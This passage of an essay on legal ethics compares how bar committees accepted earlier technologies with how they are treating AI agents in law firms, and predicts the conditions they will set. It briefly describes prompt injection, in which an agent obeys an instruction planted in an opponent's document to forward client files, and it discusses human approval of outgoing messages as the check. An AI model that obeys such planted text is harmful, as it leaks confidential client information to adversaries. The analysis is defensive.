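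The best reply to the critics is that a firm can combine the two and review much less. Suppose that 45 of the 50 outward actions in each task are requests to a research database, and that the software strips them of client information. The firm tests that arrangement and approves it once. A lawyer then checks only the five messages that send client information outside the firm. At two minutes each, the checks take 10 minutes a task instead of 100, or about 17 hours for 100 tasks instead of 167. The lawyer can also spend longer on each message and is less likely to approve it out of habit.

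California's limit on outward transmission is compatible with this if "appropriate" review can include approving a well-tested category of requests. Alabama's opinion is compatible only if one check can cover a group of actions. Both bars should confirm these readings, because lawyers who find a rule impossible to follow will probably ignore the useful part of it too.

Opinion 512 gives some support for relying on earlier tests, because it accepts that a lawyer may need to check less when experience with a tool gives good reason to trust it. LawSnap reports that this permission drew sharp criticism after Mississippi adopted the opinion word for word. For agents, relying on it is safest when the task hardly varies. Agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so checking a sample of one kind of filing should reveal a recurring leak, but it will not show what the agent will do if an opponent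 later hides an instruction in a document.

For that reason, a lawyer should still read any message that carries sensitive client information to an opponent, a court or another outsider before it is sent. Lawyers sign filings and check important letters anyway, so this gives up only a small part of what an agent saves. The firm can test whether reviewers read carefully by occasionally adding harmless test messages with the wrong recipient or attachment and counting how many they catch.

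## What settled the earlier cases and how far it applies to agents

The bars that have considered agents let lawyers use them, subject to conditions. Most earlier disputes over confidentiality ended the same way, but they took from about one to eleven years to settle, and the reasons for the outcome differed.

The table rates how much each of the six kinds of settlement contributed. The ratings are judgments based on the committees' stated reasons and on what had changed by the time they approved the technology. American tax preparers are not in the table because the IRS still requires them to get a client's consent before sending a return abroad.

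| | Mobile phones | Email | Outsourced document review | Cloud storage | Outside IT providers in Germany | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal objection | 1990 | 1995 | 2006, as conditions | 2006, as conditions | Unclear | 2023, as firms' own bans |
| General acceptance | 1999–2001 | 1999 | 2008 | 2012 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Years between | 9–11 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Unclear | 1 |
| Technical fix | Main | None | Minor | Some | Minor | Minor |
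| Reasonable care | Some | Some | Main | Main | Some | Some |
| Analogy | Minor | Main | Some | Some | None | Minor |
| Contract | None | Minor | Some | Some | Some | Main |
| Statute | Minor | Some | Minor | None | Main | None |
| Client consent | Early on only | Early on only | Main | Minor | Minor | Some |
| Restriction that remained | Consent for analog phones (Minnesota) | Extra protection for highly sensitive messages | Consent before outsiders review documents | Periodic checks on the provider | Consent for services on a single case | Consent for tools that learn from client information |

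The dates are inexact. The two years for outsourcing, for example, become 13 if the count starts with Maryland's 1995 doubts about out-of-state paralegals. States also disagreed with one another at any given time. Hazelwood's *Technology and Client Communications* contrasts New Hampshire's committee, which wanted a client's express consent before a lawyer used a mobile phone, with Arizona's, which decided in 1995 that merely using a cellular phone without a scrambler or a warning was not yet an ethical breach.

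### Which settlement did the work

Reasonable care played some part in all six cases, but it explains little by itself. The standard only requires lawyers to be sensible, so a committee could apply it and still warn them off a technology. Committees accepted a technology when the facts persuaded them that a careful lawyer could use it, and the relevant facts depended on what the outsider needed to do with the information.

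The more an outsider's work involved the content of client communications, the less a technical fix or an analogy could settle the objection. An eavesdropper with a scanner had no role in the telephone service, so the remedy was to shut the eavesdropper out, which digital handsets mostly did. An email or cloud company carries or stores messages without needing to read them. The committees accepted these services by comparing them to the post office or a warehouse, with some checking of the company for the cloud. A document reviewer has to read the client's files, and a chatbot has to process them in readable form. For those services, the committees relied on promises from the outsider, and often on the client's consent as well.

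Statutes did less to settle the objections than one might expect, except in Germany, where a criminal law had caused the problem. Hazelwood gives statutes more credit, reporting that the 1994 law against intercepting cordless calls eventually led some committees to treat cordless phones like digital cellular ones. The example is Delaware's opinion, issued seven years later, in 2001. By then Delaware's lawyers were routinely talking to clients on wireless phones, so the statute may mainly have given the committee a respectable reason to approve what lawyers were already doing.

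Client demand may explain acceptance better than any of the stated reasons. South Carolina's committee reversed itself on email within two and a half years, citing improvements in technology that it did not describe. At the time, clients such as Microsoft were insisting that their lawyers use email. In 2013, the New York City Bar Association's small-firm committee called it "inevitable" that most American lawyers would adopt the cloud at least in part, because firms that fell behind technologically could not compete. It wrote that the question had changed from whether to use the cloud to how to use it safely. If lawyers were going to adopt the cloud whatever a committee decided, its reasoning could affect only the conditions placed on their use.

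Two cases count against this explanation. Cellular phones were popular too, yet committees kept warning lawyers about them. Committees also approved the cloud well before most lawyers wanted to use it. Demand probably decided when a committee had to answer and made refusal harder, while the nature of the service decided the conditions. It is hard to be surer, because a committee would seldom cite clients' insistence as its reason for approving something. The best test would be a technology that clients badly wanted and that committees kept refusing after they understood it. Analog cellular phones come closest, but better phones replaced them before committees had refused them for long.

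### Where the harm came from

The bars' acceptance of these technologies doesn't show whether clients were safe. The ABA's annual technology survey gives a rough idea, because it asks lawyers whether their firm has ever had a security breach. In the American Bar Association's *2018 Cybersecurity* (2018), 23% said yes. The figure was 26% in 2019, according to 2Civility, a website on professionalism in law, and about 29% in 2020, according to the State Bar of Michigan. It fell to 25% in 2021, according to Reeves's *10 Takeaways from the ABA 2021 Cybersecurity Report*, and was nearly 30% in 2023. ABA Journal's *How to combat cybersecurity threats when using artificial intelligence* describes the 2023 figure as breaches within a single year, but the survey probably asked the same question as before.

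These numbers are weak evidence either way, mainly because the surveys do not show how the intruders got in. In 2019, 19% of lawyers did not know whether their firm had had a breach, and the share was higher in larger firms. In 2021, only 7% of respondents reported a breach that exposed sensitive client data. Legal IT Professionals noted that in 2016 the small firms that used the cloud most reported the fewest breaches, but cautioned that this did not prove causation. Large firms are more attractive targets, so they might well have had more breaches regardless of cloud use.

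Recent cases are more informative. The FBI's May 2026 alert, *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering*, describes a gang that has consistently targeted American law firms since spring 2023. A caller pretends to work in the firm's IT department and persuades an employee to share control of a computer. If that fails, the gang sends someone to the office with a storage device, supposedly to make a backup. The gang then copies the files and threatens to sell or publish them.

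Reams, Ahmed and colleagues investigated the same group for the security company Mandiant and found, in *Seeking Counsel* (2026), that it had targeted dozens of organizations between January and May. The intruders searched the firms' document-management systems for tax forms, audit files and client agreements. In some cases they were looking for and copying data in under an hour. In one case they took 1.7 gigabytes from an employee's cloud folder and then 14.4 more through the firm's remote desktop system. They often sent the extortion email within 30 minutes of leaving, and they gave the firm three days to respond.

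This has become common. The law firm Baker & Hostetler handled more than 30 incidents at other law firms in 2024 and nearly twice as many in 2025, and blamed the increase partly on this gang, according to ABA Journal's *Law firms see more cyberattacks, ransomware threats, new report says*. Law360's *Quinn Emanuel, McDermott Hit By Data Breaches* (2026) refers to dozens of incidents at American firms in 2026. Breaches at two more large firms affected nearly 90,000 people, and eSecurity Planet's *Baker McKenzie, Troutman* (2026) attributes both to social engineering (tricking people rather than defeating the technology).

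Ordinary mistakes cause many of the remaining breaches. BetaNews' *Data breaches in UK legal sector up over a third* (2025) reports that 37% of data breaches in the British legal sector came from sharing information with the wrong person, by email, post or word of mouth, and another 12% from losing it. Solicitors Journal also lists misaddressed email and phishing as the leading causes.

Criminals have mostly deceived law firms' own staff, and staff have sent material to the wrong people. The early committees worried instead about strangers intercepting emails in transit and providers' employees browsing through files.

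Hackers have sometimes read lawyers' email, as skeptics predicted in the 1990s, by a route close to the one they feared. In 2025 the Washington law firm Wiley Rein told clients that hackers who might be affiliated with the Chinese government had read messages in its staff's Microsoft 365 accounts, according to Grayer and Lyngaas, in *Chinese hackers suspected in breach of powerful DC law firm*. At Williams & Connolly, hackers used a previously unknown software flaw to enter a small number of lawyers' email accounts. ABA Journal's *Hackers gained access to 'small number' of attorney emails* quotes the firm as finding no evidence that they had taken anything from its databases of client files. These intruders read stored mail rather than mail in transit, and nothing suggests that a provider's employee helped them.

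There may be more such cases than are on record, because spies try to hide their thefts, whereas extortionists must announce theirs to get paid. Bloomberg Government's *Wiley Rein Sued for Exposing Sensitive Info After Cyberattack* describes a lawsuit alleging that the hackers had access to the firm's systems for eight months, starting as early as July 2024, and that the firm found out only in June 2025. So the committees were probably right that interception would seldom harm ordinary clients, but it is less clear that they were right about clients whose affairs interest a foreign government.

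Lawyers' own precautions contributed little to the good results. In 2019, 27% of lawyers reviewed a cloud provider's terms of service and 4% negotiated a confidentiality agreement, according to 2Civility. ABA Journal reported that 25% reviewed ethics opinions on the cloud. If cloud storage has been reasonably safe anyway, that is mostly because the providers were good at security. Providers' security is less likely to protect firms that use agents, because the firm decides what its agent may open and whom it may email.

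The record of harm also makes the objection to agents stronger than the early objections to email. Interception, which worried the critics of email, turned out to be a minor cause of harm. Critics of agents worry that an agent will send information to the wrong person or obey an impostor, and law firms already lose client information through both kinds of mistake.

### Objections that never lapsed

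Some warnings have survived. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 498* (2021), on working outside a traditional office, told lawyers to disable the listening function of smart speakers and virtual assistants while discussing client matters, unless the device "is assisting the lawyer's law practice". It reasoned that lawyers who otherwise left the function on were exposing client information to outsiders unnecessarily and increasing the risk of hacking. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Dear Ethics Committee* column repeated the advice.

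Popularity didn't make smart speakers acceptable, because a speaker in the lawyer's kitchen does nothing for the client. Switching it off takes a few seconds, so the burden B in Learned Hand's formula is close to zero, and even a small probability of harm justifies the precaution. The exception for devices that help with the work fits this explanation, since they have a benefit to weigh against the risk. New York City's committee allowed meeting recorders, which use similar technology, with the client's consent.

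The warning about highly sensitive email has lasted since the 1990s. In Opinion 498 the committee again reminded lawyers that relying on unencrypted email is not always reasonable. Hazelwood describes a similar warning about public Wi-Fi in a 2010 California opinion, which concerned a lawyer who took a firm laptop to public places. The California committee concluded that the lawyer could violate duties of confidentiality and competence by using a public wireless connection without encryption and a firewall. For a sensitive matter, the lawyer might have to avoid the connection or get the client's informed consent.

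Committees have also repeatedly rejected consent from clients who don't know what they are agreeing to. New Hampshire's 1992 opinion on mobile phones suggested that a single consent at the start of a case might not be enough, depending on the client's sophistication and the sensitivity of the call. In 1999, a Missouri opinion on email rejected a standard consent form because the risk depended on where the client read messages and what they contained. In 2024, the ABA rejected standard clauses about AI for much the same reason. A clause stating that the firm "may use AI agents" would probably meet the same objection, since the client couldn't learn from it what the agent can open or send.

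Restrictions that protect someone other than the lawyer's client have also lasted. Even Leben, who favors wider use of AI, accepts that a protective order can forbid what the ethics rules allow. A client's enthusiasm for AI is no reason to relax such an order.

### Do agents differ in kind?

Murray (2026), in *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy*, concludes that the existing principles of legal ethics are sufficient for AI and that lawyers need to apply them carefully. But Murray also separates generative AI, which mainly affects the tasks lawyers do, from agents, which affect professional autonomy and judgment and test the limits of delegation. In one of Murray's examples, a lawyer lets an agent negotiate a settlement without telling the client. The lawyer would have much the same problem after handing the negotiation to an unlicensed assistant, so the example is better evidence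 that existing principles are sufficient than that agents test the limits of delegation.

Agents differ in kind from email and cloud storage in that a lawyer could do everything an earlier settlement required and still not reduce the main risk. A firm can encrypt its messages, investigate the provider and sign an excellent contract, and its agent can still email the interview notes to the opponent. Leben's argument from the 1999 email opinion is a good argument for accepting a provider's restricted access to client information, but it does not cover what the agent does with that information on the firm's instructions.

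The better precedent for agents is outsourced document review. Like an agent, a contract reviewer reads the client's files, judges which ones matter and acts on that judgment under a lawyer's supervision. The committees knew reviewers would make mistakes but still allowed lawyers to use them, as long as the lawyers chose them carefully and checked their work. If agents differ from reviewers too, it must be for one of four reasons.

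**An agent can't be sworn to secrecy or disciplined.** A human reviewer, by contrast, signs a confidentiality agreement and can be fired for breaking it. The best reply to this objection is that American bars couldn't discipline a paralegal in Hyderabad either, so they held the American lawyer responsible. A firm can also restrict software more tightly than a person. If an agent can't open a folder, it can't send what is in it, whereas a reviewer can walk out with a document despite having promised secrecy. Such restrictions help less with files the agent must open to do its job. Fear of dismissal may make a person stop and ask about a doubtful case, and an agent lacks that fear. Permissions and approval before sending make up for most of this loss.

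**Outsiders' text can steer an agent.** People are easy to steer too, as the thefts from law firms have shown. In some of the cases that Reams and colleagues investigated, employees collected files from the firm's document system and emailed them to the thieves, believing they were helping the IT department. An agent following a hidden instruction could hardly have done more for the thieves. The remedies are similar too, since Reams and colleagues recommend blocking unauthorized remote-access software as well as training staff.

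Agents differ in an important way from the employees, whom the thieves had to deceive about who was calling. A human reviewer who finds the sentence "forward this file to the following address" in an opponent's contract knows that the opponent wrote it and has no authority to give orders. An agent may act on the same sentence because it receives both the contract and the lawyer's instructions as text. None of the earlier settlements dealt with a helper that might follow instructions in the documents it was hired to read.

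**One error can repeat across many matters.** An agent may make the same mistake in fifty cases, whereas hurried employees would make different ones. But a firm that finds a repeated error can correct it everywhere at once, which it can't do with its employees. Bar committees have also accepted this sort of risk before. They allowed cloud storage even though a break-in at one provider could expose the clients of many firms, because each firm's own server might have been easier to attack. Repetition makes testing more important, but the risk differs only in degree from those the bars have already accepted.

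**A sent disclosure can't be recalled.** The same was true of a misdirected fax or email. Rule 502 can restore the privilege whether an agent or a secretary sent the document, but the opponent will still know what it said. The firm may find out later when an agent makes the mistake. Someone who emails the wrong client may notice the name a minute later and telephone. An agent that didn't detect the error can't report it, so the firm has to look for it in the log.

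Only the second reason supports treating an agent as different in kind from a human reviewer, and it affects what counts as adequate supervision. With a person, the committees could rely on training, a promise and occasional checks. An agent may follow a planted instruction despite good training and a perfect record, so the lawyer has to limit the possible damage in advance by restricting what the agent can open and holding its messages for approval. Mobile phones offer a precedent for this, since they became acceptable when the equipment made eavesdropping difficult, not when the law prohibited it.

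### Predictions

The earlier cases and the guidance issued so far support the following predictions for the United States. The percentages are judgments, not calculations, and the conditions may differ from those predicted even if the prediction about permission is right.

| Subject | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | No state will prohibit lawyers from using agents on client matters before the end of 2029 | 90% |
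| Conditions | Most state ethics opinions on agents issued by the end of 2028 will call for a person to approve messages that carry sensitive client information outside the firm | 85% |
| Conditions | Most of those opinions will require the client's informed consent for every use of an agent | 10% |
| Speed | The ABA will publish a formal opinion allowing agents, with conditions, by the end of 2028 | 80% |
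| Speed | More than half of lawyers in the ABA's 2028 technology survey will report using agents for legal work | 50% |
| Lasting restrictions | In 2031, bars will still generally tell lawyers to approve court filings and settlement offers before an agent sends them | 85% |
| Lasting restrictions | In 2031, at least one state will still call for a documented human check before every action an agent takes | 15% |

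The 2026 guidance in California, Oregon and Alabama already lets lawyers use agents, as predicted. A badly drafted statute is the main threat to that prediction. If courts read California's Senate Bill 574 as broadly as one published description does, lawyers there could hardly use an agent on a client's files, even if the State Bar's guidance allows it.

The guidance mostly supports the first prediction about conditions. California and Alabama already call for such approval, while Oregon, whose opinion is mainly about prospective clients, only recommends it. Committees are unlikely to require consent for every use of an agent, because they have usually dropped that requirement as a technology became familiar. They kept the requirement for outside reviewers, so they may well keep it for an agent that negotiates or deals with opponents on its own.

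Early evidence suggests that bar associations are responding to AI faster than they did to email. Three state bars issued guidance on agents in 2026, about a year after A&O Shearman announced the agents it was developing with Harvey, and none began with a ban. The ABA published Opinion 512 about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, whereas its opinion on email came four years after the first objection. How quickly lawyers will adopt agents is harder to predict. Use of cloud storage among lawyers didn't pass 50% until 2017, long after most committees had approved it, though lawyers have taken up chatbots faster. Some lawyers will use agents without knowing it, as some did with the cloud, because software companies are likely to build agents into products that firms already own.

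It's too early to tell from the guidance which restrictions will last. Lawyers will probably go on approving filings and settlement offers, because the check takes little effort, a mistake could do great harm, and the lawyer is responsible for the document anyway. None of these reasons applies to checking every action an agent takes in routine work. Requiring that would resemble North Carolina's mandatory list for cloud providers, which the committee abandoned within months because firms could not have complied.

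A serious leak by a law firm's agent would probably lead to stricter conditions on using agents rather than a ban. The recent thefts show how much harm thieves can do with access to a searchable document system, yet the usual advice to firms is to secure these systems rather than return to paper.

### How much the cases can prove

Six cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Committees copied one another's opinions on email and the cloud, and the same ABA committee issued the leading opinions on email, outsourcing and chatbots. The approvals may therefore reflect the habits of a small group more than the technologies themselves.

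The selection is a more serious problem. The cases are in the table because they were settled, so it's no surprise that they all ended in acceptance. Laplace's rule of succession gives a sense of how much this matters. It estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts, assuming no other information, as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With six acceptances in six cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of 7/8, or about 88%, that the next technology will be accepted. But the committees never generally approved analog mobile phones, which fell out of use. If phones count as a failure and smart speakers are added as a second, there are five acceptances in seven cases, and the estimate falls to 6/9, or about 67%. The rule also assumes that nobody picked the cases for their outcome. History alone therefore doesn't justify 90% confidence that bars will let lawyers use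 agents. That confidence depends mainly on what state bars have already done in 2026.

The predictions should not be applied outside the United States. Five of the six cases are American, and they depended on a flexible standard that a committee could quickly reinterpret. German lawyers had to wait for parliament to change the law, and the 2017 reform relies on promises of secrecy that an agent can't make. The statute also has no rule for deciding who has committed an offence when the agent emails the wrong person.
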